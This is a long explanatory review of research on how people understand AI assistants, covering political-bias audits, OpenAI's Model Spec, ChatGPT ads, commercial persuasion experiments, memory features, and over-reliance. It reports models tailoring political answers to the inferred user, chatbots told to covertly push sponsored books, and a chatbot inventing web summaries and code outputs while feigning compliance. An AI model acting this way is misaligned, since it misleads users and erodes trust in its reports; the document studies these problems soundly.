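Most published measurements show that AI assistants lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) draws on 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on three instruments, including the Political Compass Test, but their answers shifted substantially when the prompt indicated that the person asking was a conservative Republican.

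The paper compares this to a familiar problem in survey research, where people give different answers depending on who seems to be interviewing them. A model that receives a political questionnaire with no other context may produce answers that suit the sort of person who sends such questionnaires, presumably a researcher. If so, part of the measured political lean comes from the model adapting its answers to an imagined academic, and a user who has mentioned voting Republican would get different answers.

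*Framing the Narrative* (2026) extends the point to ten models, ten political topics and three countries. The models' stances shifted when the tests varied the political terms in a question, added a politically loaded premise, or stated the user's ideology. The paper recommends that audits report how far a model's stance shifts as well as where it starts. These results are strong evidence against the belief that an assistant would give everyone the same answer. They also make "no political slant" harder to test, because a model might lean left when the question is plain and right when a conservative asks it, and the average would not describe what either user sees.

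A score near the centre is ambiguous too. One hypothesis in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) is that the smallest models often score there because the content of the questions barely affects their answers, not because they are moderate. On a scale from −2 to +2, a model that answers at random will average about zero, and so will one that gives strongly left-wing answers to half the questions and strongly right-wing answers to the other half. The control version of GPT-3.5 scored near the centre while taking a stance on only 24% of the questions.

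Neutral could mean the middle of public opinion, equal space for each side, or the consensus of experts. These often conflict, and no questionnaire can settle which is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment included the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, which fits the Democrats' position, and that tax cuts pay for themselves, which fits the Republicans'. Academic economists mostly reject both. An assistant that reports their consensus will sound right-wing on rent and left-wing on taxes. If it gives each side equal weight, it will be balanced but, by the economists' standard, misleading on both issues.

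### What OpenAI says it aims for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) set out the aim that the assistant should not steer users towards an agenda and should be objective by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, which means the user may override it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that personalisation should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule. Under these rules, ChatGPT may argue one side if the user asks it to, but should not become less objective because it has learned the user's politics.

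OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through its hidden instructions. This covers deliberate slant in the instructions, but the model could still have a slant it picked up in training. The commitment also does not cover other companies' products. The 2025 Spec encouraged but did not require developers who build on OpenAI's models to follow its principles on personalisation.

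OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the "red line" principles had not changed and that users could still explicitly override user-level rules.

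The revision does say more about context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to what it knows of the user without overgeneralising, and work it in silently or naturally where possible. OpenAI therefore aims for objectivity, but it is not trying to give everyone the same answer, as a user might expect. The audits give some reason to doubt that models can adapt to a person's preferences without also adapting the facts.

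### Advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Ads may appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu plans, or on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to someone under 18. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google had already brought ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by that December.

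In ChatGPT, ads usually appear below the reply, with a label. OpenAI's original announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, promised that ads would always be "clearly labeled as sponsored" and visually separate from the answer. In June, *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), an article on the trade site SEO-Day, reported that the label had changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved from the top left of the box to the right. OpenAI also prohibits political ads, and ads of any kind near conversations about politics or health.

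OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's replies, and that the model can't see an ad unless the user chooses to share it. By its account, the ad system does use the current conversation to choose an ad, along with advertisers' bids and, if the user has left personalisation on, past chats and saved memory. OpenAI therefore earns money from users' questions even if, as it says, advertisers don't influence the answers. Outsiders cannot verify the separation because they would need access to instructions and logs that OpenAI keeps private.

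### Whether people notice sponsored answers

The separation matters because people are bad at noticing when a chatbot is selling something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books chose one to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

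If people had chosen at random, about 20% of their choices would have been sponsored books. The share was 22.4% with the search page, 26.8% with a chatbot that displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose them. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, though those who did identified the books it had promoted with 80% accuracy. When the chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias and 40.7% chose a sponsored book, so concealment made the persuasion harder to spot but also weaker.

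Another group got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. The researchers scored detection as the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. The warning and labels raised this score from 17.9% to 35.1%, which is still low for people who could see the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought of a labelled promotion as bias. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book changed much less, falling from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a significant difference. The standard errors are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about twelve points, so this result doesn't show that labels do nothing.

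All participants could swap their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. After the researchers explained the experiment and offered the choice again, that share fell by about five percentage points in each group that had used a chatbot designed to persuade, including the group with labels. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

These results don't transfer directly to ChatGPT's ads. OpenAI says the model doesn't promote the advertiser, so the closest comparison is with the groups in which sponsored books only had a better position, where the effect was small. The results for the persuading chatbot are more relevant to what could happen with a sponsored agent, or with a shopping assistant whose owner instructs it to favour certain products.

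Users who suspect that an assistant is biased have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models with instructions that gently steered them towards sponsored products, and found that asking for a table could defeat the steering. The request took about thirty tokens, the pieces of text a model works in. But this helps only people who think to ask. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which users often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's answers, and sometimes preferred the answers whose advertising was undisclosed.

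### Whether the belief makes people easier to persuade

Someone who thinks an assistant is neutral may examine its arguments less closely. To test whether this matters, DiGiuseppe and Robison tried to remove the belief. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Of the people they first approached, 93% held at least one of the six. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1), which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

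Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general warning that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources, so its answers might be biased against their own side. The fourth group read the same message plus facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both parties' supporters in this group also saw a photograph of Altman with a leading politician from the opposing party.

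Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4, before and after the attempt to persuade them. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group and 0.86 points in the group that read about Altman, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan message reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general warning made no detectable difference. In the control group, 34% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% in the group that read about Altman.

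In the transcripts, people who had read about Altman wrote more and argued back more, which suggests how the message worked. There was little sign that they dismissed ChatGPT or lost interest. To measure arguing, the researchers had a language model compare transcripts two at a time and judge which participant had argued more, then turned these judgments into a score for each person. They scored dismissiveness the same way. ChatGPT had less influence on those who had read about Altman, and they also rated it as less persuasive (*d* = −0.31) and reported slightly less trust in AI chatbots generally (*d* = −0.10).

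The message attacked ChatGPT's credibility but gave no information about immigration, rent or taxes. Republicans and Democrats read opposite accounts of the same model's slant, so the accounts can't both have been accurate. The message also weakened the effect of a correction that was accurate, at least by the standard of academic economics. People who had become suspicious were harder to persuade, but nothing suggests that they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Since ChatGPT never argued for a falsehood, we don't know whether suspicion would have protected them from one.

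The experiment is also only indirect evidence about neutrality. No participant read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, and the general warning, which also said that ChatGPT was not perfectly neutral, had no measurable effect. People seem to have resisted because they believed ChatGPT was biased against them. A user who thinks every assistant is biased could still be as easy to persuade as one who thinks none are.

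### Noticing bias, knowing about AI and disliking the source

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the models were politically slanted, and nobody warned the 299 participants. People moved towards the model's side even when they supported the other one. When they divided the city budget, for example, Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

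The 54% who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not, but this is weak evidence that recognising bias offers no protection. Only about 100 people recognised it, and they said so after the conversation, so some may have noticed only after their minds had changed. The researchers also did not assign who would notice the bias, so the people who noticed might have been influenced more if they had missed it.

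The more hopeful finding, that people who knew about AI were less affected, is no firmer. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI as more or less than the general population's. Democrats who rated theirs higher were significantly less influenced on conservative topics (*p* = 0.01), and two of the eight budget comparisons pointed the same way but fell short of the usual threshold for significance. In a dozen independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the one for Democrats about one time in nine. Fisher and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis-generating".

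*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment that varied only what people believed about where a model came from. In April 2026, 403 Americans debated either government surveillance or the effects of social media with a chatbot. Half of the conditions introduced it as "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half as "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means closer to the chatbot's position, participants' average position rose from 25.4 to 35.8 after three rounds, and the label did not significantly affect the change.

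The label affected one kind of trust, but participants' views shifted just as much with either label. Before the debate, participants gave the "Chinese" model lower ratings for qualities such as sincerity and concern for users (*d* = 0.26), but not for competence. Afterwards, they rated the two models about equally objective. They also argued with both in much the same way, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

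Differences between the messages may explain why a belief about the source reduced persuasion by more than a quarter in one experiment and had no effect in another. The partisan warning gave people a reason to expect answers that were wrong in a direction they disliked. The description of ZhengheAI praised it as state of the art and contained no accusation. It also had no obvious relevance to whether social media makes people stupid, whereas a claim about party bias is directly relevant to an argument about taxes. Liu and colleagues offer the related explanation that a foreign rival may seem more distant to Americans than the opposing party does.

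Sample size may also explain part of the difference. The strong partisan warning had an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations, and Liu and colleagues designed their study to detect effects of 0.28 or more, so it could have missed an effect as large as the warning's in participants' own ratings. The transcripts make this less likely, because the positions people expressed during the debate moved equally far under both labels, to within 0.20 standard deviations.

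Timing may explain why noticing the bias did not help in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues. Someone who becomes suspicious halfway through a conversation has already absorbed part of the argument, while people who had read the partisan warning expected bias from the first message and argued back throughout. But an early and accurate warning is not always enough. The book buyers who knew from the start that their chatbot would promote certain titles, and could see which ones, still chose them more than half the time. They had no position to defend, unlike a partisan who hears that ChatGPT favours the other side.

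## Beliefs about what the assistant remembers

Much of the information an assistant uses to adapt its answers to a person comes from what users call its memory. They use the word for four different things: the current conversation, saved memory, a search over past chats, and the use of chats to train later models. Deleting a chat affects each of these differently.

### Four things called memory

The software sends the current conversation to the model again with each new message, so the model can refer to something from ten minutes ago without having learned anything. In a new chat, the model starts without the earlier conversation.

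The company stores saved memory on its servers and links it to the user's account. Saved memory may be a list of notes, such as "User is a vegetarian", or a summary that the product keeps rewriting. The product selects what to save, or the user asks it to save something. It then adds relevant parts to later contexts. Users can generally read and delete saved memory in the settings.

A search over past chats uses the old conversations themselves, which stay in the user's history until the user or an automatic timer deletes them. The software looks for passages relevant to the new question and copies them into the model's context. If it searches for the wrong words, or doesn't search at all, the model answers as though the old conversation never happened.

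To train a later model for all its users, a company collects chats, sometimes has people read and rate them, and uses them to adjust the model's weights. No user can inspect or delete what one chat contributed to the weights. Training is a very poor way to remember an individual, because a single chat has a tiny effect among so many. The people who read the chats are a more realistic privacy concern than the model remembering someone from training.

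### What the products do in late 2026

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a system that can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions and, on some plans and in some regions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. An "improved" version continually updates a broad summary of the user, while the older version keeps a list of separate items. ChatGPT looks for context in the user's history only when it is likely to help, not for every reply.

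Claude's saved memory and chat search are separate features. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, but only paying users can have it search their old chats. Claude may therefore have a free user's job saved in memory but be unable to find last week's conversation about it.

Gemini's main setting is Keep activity, which controls whether Google stores chats in the user's account and is on by default for adults. A separate Memory setting lets Gemini use the stored chats to personalise replies. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives consent as the legal basis for this personalisation under European Union and United Kingdom law. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Gemini's use of past chats was reaching free users around the world, except in Europe.

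| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory across chats | Depends on plan, region and settings | Depends on eligibility, region and settings | On by default for individual plans, off for Team and Enterprise |
| Health details from chats | May enter memory | May affect later replies | Not saved unless the user opts in |
| After the user deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it can remain | Gemini stops using it to personalise replies | Saved topics made from it remain |
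| Sign shown to the user | "Sources" below some replies | "Your saved info" among a reply's sources | Links to the old chats it used |
| Chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Temporary chat | Incognito chat |

The rules on deletion are the easiest to get wrong. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which announced the feature, already said that deleting a chat does not erase the memories made from it. To remove something completely, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. In Anthropic's older memory system for Claude, which some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removed it from memory. In the new system it does not, so users who learned the old rule before switching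 are now mistaken.

Turning memory off also works differently in ChatGPT and Claude. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may form memories from chats that took place in between, provided they are still in the history. Claude does not go back and add conversations that took place while memory was paused.

The signs that memory contributed to a reply can be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI says that its Sources list may not show everything that shaped a reply, and Google says in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that Gemini may sometimes show its label by mistake. Google has also introduced a page where users can read and edit what Gemini has gathered about them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported in November that the page was officially available only to American adults on a paid plan, but found that it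 also worked on a free account abroad, in a browser but not in the mobile app. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, presents the page as a way to check exactly what Gemini knows. This may overstate what the page shows, since Google does not promise that the summary is complete and OpenAI says that ChatGPT's is not.

Separate settings control whether companies train on users' chats. OpenAI may train on chats and memories from personal accounts unless the user turns this off, but by default it does not train on content from business accounts. Google trains on Gemini chats while Keep activity is on. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy, disconnected from the user's account, for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. In 2025, Anthropic began asking individual users whether it could train on their chats.

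### Two opposite errors

How much an assistant remembers depends on the account and its settings. Some people believe that it remembers everything they say, and others believe that it forgets when they close the window, but neither belief is true or false in general. When a Claude subscriber with the default settings opens a new chat, Claude may still have their job in memory and can search for the old conversation. If the same person uses a work account where the employer has left memory off and manages its own encryption keys, which rules out searching old chats, Claude will start afresh.

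The belief that an assistant remembers everything is wrong about saved memory in all three products, because each saves or uses only some information. Claude will not save certain details even if the user asks, including criminal history, immigration status and bank account numbers. The belief is more accurate about storage. By default, Gemini keeps ordinary chats in the user's account for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner, even if it never uses them again.

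People who say that an assistant "forgets" a conversation often don't distinguish between the assistant being unable to use it and the company no longer having it. A temporary chat with Gemini stays on Google's servers for 72 hours. An incognito chat on a Claude Team or Enterprise account does not enter Claude's memory or the employee's history, but the organisation's owners can export it for at least 30 days. If an employee discusses an illness in an incognito chat, the employer may therefore be able to read it.

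Users who wrongly think the assistant remembers everything may not repeat an allergy when asking for a recipe. Those who wrongly think it forgets may reveal things they would otherwise keep private, or assume that a new chat will give an opinion uninfluenced by earlier ones.

### How 18 users explained memory

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers grouped participants' explanations into four mental models but did not count how many people held each.

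Some participants thought that memory lasts for a single conversation. One said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". A second group thought that chats become part of the training data, so that memory is a kind of continuous training. A third group, often people with technical experience, thought that the assistant actively processes what they write. One of them imagined it analysing a conversation, extracting the points worth keeping and placing them in a separate "memory". A fourth group, which included an AI researcher who had never used the feature, said they didn't know how memory worked.

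Each of the three actual models describes fairly well one thing that people call memory. The single-conversation model describes the context, the training model describes what may happen to chats later, and the idea of extracting points into a separate store is close to how saved memory works. One participant spoke of "the stacking of text content", which is almost exactly what the software does within a conversation. Participants mistook one of these for all of the assistant's memory. None of the models included a search over past chats.

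Zhang and colleagues treat the single-conversation model as a misconception, but it may have been correct for some participants. Participants used many products besides ChatGPT, including Kimi, Doubao and Poe, and some of these may not have had memory across chats. The sample was also a small group of young, well-educated people, most of whom were studying or had studied technical subjects, so the findings are hard to generalise.

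These theories affected what people did. Some opened a new chat to "reset" an assistant that kept following a bad instruction. This works if the instruction is only in the old conversation, but it may not work if the product has saved the instruction as a preference, because the software may add it to the new chat. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight people about memory in AI companions and general assistants. One had deliberately started a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal problem brought into it. Others complained that information they had deliberately shared never affected later replies.

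Believing that an assistant remembers by training on conversations creates a different problem. One participant worried that personal data was going into training "from the very beginning", and participants generally protected themselves by withholding details, disguising them or not using the feature. Withholding a detail keeps it out of every kind of memory. But someone who thinks memory is training might turn off training to make ChatGPT forget an illness, which would not delete the saved memory.

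### What programmers asked for

O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, tried to infer people's beliefs from what they asked an assistant to do, rather than from what they said about their beliefs in interviews. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that anonymous users had between April 2023 and May 2024 with a free chatbot running on OpenAI models. The chatbot could not browse the web, run code, accept files or produce images, and it had no accounts and no memory between sessions. Because the researchers knew these limits, they could tell when a user had asked for something impossible.

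In the first attempt to sort these requests, several people labelled the same 29 conversations and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They could not decide, for example, whether someone who asks if a program "works" expects the chatbot to run it. The researchers therefore kept only eight misconceptions that left clear traces, and kappa rose to 0.72 on a new sample.

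Two language models then screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code and flagged possible cases. A third model proposed labels. One researcher checked every candidate, and three others rechecked 100 each. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, the researchers had 754 candidates, and 450 of these contained at least one of the eight misconceptions.

Nearly half of these, 221, involved web access. Users gave the chatbot links to documentation or asked it to collect data from a page it could not open. In 84 conversations they asked it to run code or supply the output, as in "can you run the above code and test if it works". Only eight showed that the user believed the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. In one, the user asked the chatbot to remind them of a system message from "earlier". The researchers did not count people who pasted in the old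 conversation, since those users apparently knew that the chatbot could not see it.

Another five users typed "clear" or something similar, apparently to wipe the conversation. No such command existed, so the input was added to the conversation as another message and the earlier messages stayed in the context. The chatbot never told any of the users this, and in one case it answered "Understood!" and wished the user happy coding. All five carried on, usually with a new task. Some may have realised that the command hadn't worked, but others could have believed that they had reset the chatbot.

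The chatbot's replies often gave users no reason to change their minds. It explicitly said it could not do something in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations, although the automatic count misses less direct admissions. The figure was 62.9% for requests for images and other non-text output, 35.7% for running code and 25.3% for web access. In some of the rest, the chatbot made things up. It gave "key points" from a linked page that described a different method, and reported the results of programs it had never run. When a user said that a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, it offered to continue that conversation.

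Of the internet addresses from which someone asked for web access, 18% had such requests in more than one conversation, whereas nobody who asked for an image was seen asking again. Perhaps people stop believing the assistant can do something when they see it fail, but keep believing it can when it makes up a result. But O'Brien and colleagues note that people who could not get an image may have gone elsewhere, in which case the log would show no repeat even if they still believed the assistant could make one.

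A prompt is weak evidence of what a user believes. Someone who asks "Do you remember our last convo?" may not know whether the chatbot does, and someone who asks for an image may be testing what it can do. Others may have pasted in a homework assignment without thinking about which parts the chatbot could handle. The counts are also minimums, since the screening may have missed cases.

The low number for memory, eight cases in 11,429 conversations, is especially hard to interpret. WildChat had no accounts, so its users had less reason to expect memory than someone who signs in to ChatGPT and sees a list of old chats. The method can also detect only users who expect too much memory. A user who thinks the assistant forgets everything will explain their project again from the beginning, which leaves no trace of the error. The number is therefore almost no help in estimating how many users expect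 too much memory or too little.

Many of the same requests would be reasonable today, such as asking ChatGPT about last week's conversation. WildChat also shows the difference between memory and storage. The chatbot lost access to each conversation as soon as it ended, but the people running it kept the transcripts and published them with the users' consent.

### What ChatGPT saved unasked

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users to examine what the assistant had saved. The users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it to research. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of them, with 2,050 entries in all.

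Users had asked ChatGPT to save very few of these entries. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no such request in the message that led to the entry. They looked for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they may have missed requests worded differently. They may also have missed requests in other languages, because the examples they list are English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But a few missed requests would not change the conclusion that ChatGPT chose most of what it saved.

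ChatGPT also left out most of what users told it. The 2,050 entries came from conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or roughly one entry for every eleven messages. The rate across all conversations can't be higher, because the researchers counted only conversations that had produced at least one entry. These users would have been wrong to think that ChatGPT saved everything they said or only what they asked it to save.

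About 28% of memory entries contained personal data as European law defines it, such as names or details of a person's economic or social identity. About 7% contained data in the law's special categories, which include health, religion and political opinions. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save such sensitive information unless asked.

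The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of entries, mainly about what people wanted, but also their feelings, plans and beliefs. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Another described someone who relied on ChatGPT's advice because they had limited access to doctors and little money. These users may not have thought of what they shared as information for a profile.

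GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the classification. On a sample that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time for psychological content but only 74% of the time for personal data, so the 7% figure for special categories could easily be off by several percentage points.

Most memory entries were faithful to what users had said. GPT-4o judged that 77% were stated or paraphrased in the user's history, 14% were reasonable inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. On average, 84% of an entry's words appeared in the history, but this is a more generous test because a long history will contain most ordinary words. The history also included earlier memories, so one mistaken entry could count as support for the next.

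Some of the apparent errors were rating mistakes, because GPT-4o, which did the rating, could not see files that users had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT had guessed. After a user asked for bands like Nirvana, it saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true, though the user might have been choosing music for someone else. Each person had about 32 entries, and 9% of entries had weak or no support, which is roughly three doubtful notes per person. These do little harm when they are about a band, but one about an illness could affect ChatGPT's advice for months.

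The study shows what ChatGPT saved, but not how often any of it affected a later answer. It covers the older list of separate entries, not the newer summary. The summary may save different things, and its statements will be harder to trace back to individual messages.

### An illness mentioned once

Suppose someone tells an assistant they have diabetes while asking for a recipe, then deletes the chat the same evening. A month later, they open a new chat and ask where to go for a week in July. They have not mentioned the diabetes anywhere else.

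If a user deletes a chat in which they mentioned diabetes, a new conversation doesn't contain that chat, and a search over past chats can't find it. If they had also mentioned diabetes in another chat and forgotten about it, a search could still find that one. ChatGPT or Gemini could also bring an email from a clinic into the context if the user had connected their email account and allowed the assistant to use it.

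The products differ in saved memory. ChatGPT may have saved a note about the diabetes, and the note would remain after the deletion. Judging by the donated histories, most single remarks are not saved, but the feature tends to keep lasting facts such as a long-term illness. If the note exists, ChatGPT might suggest places with a mild climate, where insulin keeps better, or include the illness in a web search.

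With its default settings, Claude would not have saved the user's diabetes. The first time Claude does not save something because it is sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on such memories. Turning them on would not save the earlier remark, because the setting applies only from then on. If the user had already turned them on, Claude could have saved the diabetes as a topic, and the memory would have remained after the chat ended, as in ChatGPT.

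Gemini may have used the mention of diabetes to personalise replies while the chat existed, but Google says deleting the chat stops this. This doesn't apply if the user asked Gemini to remember the diabetes, because Gemini keeps such instructions until the user deletes them separately.

Google may have used the chat for training if the settings allowed it, and one of its reviewers may have read the chat before the user deleted it. Neither would normally bring the diabetes into this person's travel advice, because the model's weights are the same for everyone and Google's reviewed copy is no longer connected to the account.

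The user may not be able to tell from the reply which of these things happened. If the reply does not mention diabetes, the assistant may have no record of it or may not have treated the record as relevant. A recommendation for somewhere with good hospitals could come from a saved note, or it could be what the assistant tells everyone. The user can look for a note in the memory settings and delete it. If the illness matters to the trip, it is safer to mention it again, since none of the three companies promises that its assistant will use a remembered detail in a later answer.

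## Whether mistaken beliefs make people rely on wrong answers

Mistaken beliefs about memory can do harm directly, as when someone doesn't repeat an allergy. The harm from thinking that an assistant looks up its answers is less direct. The usual case for correcting that belief goes like this:

1. Many users think that an assistant looks up its answers.
2. Users who think so trust the answers more.
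3. Users who trust the answers more accept more wrong ones.
4. Correcting the belief would therefore reduce over-reliance.

The survey in which 45% of Americans chose the database supports the opening premise, though the premise is loosely worded. But even if the next two premises are also true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because correlations don't show what would happen if someone intervened. Perhaps easy-going people tend both to assume there is a database and to accept what they read. If so, correcting the assumption wouldn't make them less easy-going, and they would still accept what they read.

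Correlations also weaken along a chain. Suppose the belief that assistants look up their answers correlates with trust at 0.3, and trust correlates with accepting wrong answers at 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the belief affects acceptance only by increasing trust, and nothing else connects them, the belief will correlate with accepting wrong answers at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If other things do connect them, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. Experiments that change what people believe are therefore more useful here than surveys.

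### From belief to trust

There is little direct evidence that people trust AI assistants more when they believe the assistants look up their answers. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people who thought answers came from the internet disagreed about whether to check them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, cites a 2025 finding by Tully, Longoni and Appel that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because they are more likely to see it as magical. That is a different belief from seeing it as a database.

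An early experiment showed that a description can change how people rate a chatbot. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was caring, had no motives, or was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told it was caring believed this, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. People in the "caring" group rated its advice more highly. They also wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, so the description became partly true. The experiment varied what people were told about the chatbot's motives and did not test whether they accepted wrong answers.

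*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* comes closer, because one of its videos explained how a model produces text. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The "machine" video explained next-word prediction with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the", which a model might complete with "beach" or "mountains" based on clues such as "favorite" and "summer". The "tool" video covered uses and tips, and the "companion" video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend.

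The machine video explained that the software predicts words, which should have lowered trust if people trust assistants because they imagine a database. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the machine video and no video in between. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48), and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

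The companion video made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, such as reasoning and having intentions, yet its viewers reported the lowest trust in the models' output. The survey did not track the belief that models look up their answers, so we can't tell how many viewers of the machine video had held that belief or gave it up.

### From trust to wrong answers

There is better evidence that people who trust chatbots more also accept more of their wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

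The odds of accepting a wrong answer roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in trust in chatbots, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. The odds of accepting a right answer also rose by about 70%, and trust made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. If the chatbot had usually been right, more trusting participants would presumably have done better than less trusting ones. Participants rated their trust after the task, so agreeing with the chatbot for twenty minutes may have led some to report more trust.

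Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, questions whether trust and checking are opposites. In a survey of 153 people, mostly students and mostly daily users of chatbots, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between trusting chatbots and checking their answers was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. One participant usually trusted the chatbot but always checked its answers.

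This null result is only weak evidence against a correlation. When Pyae left out five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12 (−0.28 to 0.04). Pyae also measured trust and checking with one question each, and the noise in single-question measures pulls correlations towards zero. If each question had a reliability of 0.6 (1 would mean no noise), a true correlation of −0.2 would show up as −0.12.

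The browser records also show that trust is related to checking. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with more trust were much less likely to open ordinary websites and more likely to question the same chatbot again. Most participants were consistent across questions, with 82 opening at least one ordinary website for every question and 63 never opening any. There was no detectable difference in checking between right and wrong chatbot answers. Pyae's survey shows that a person can trust an assistant and still say they check it, but the browser records are better evidence of what people do.

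Opening ordinary websites to check answers did not predict accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may therefore come from differences between people rather than from the tools.

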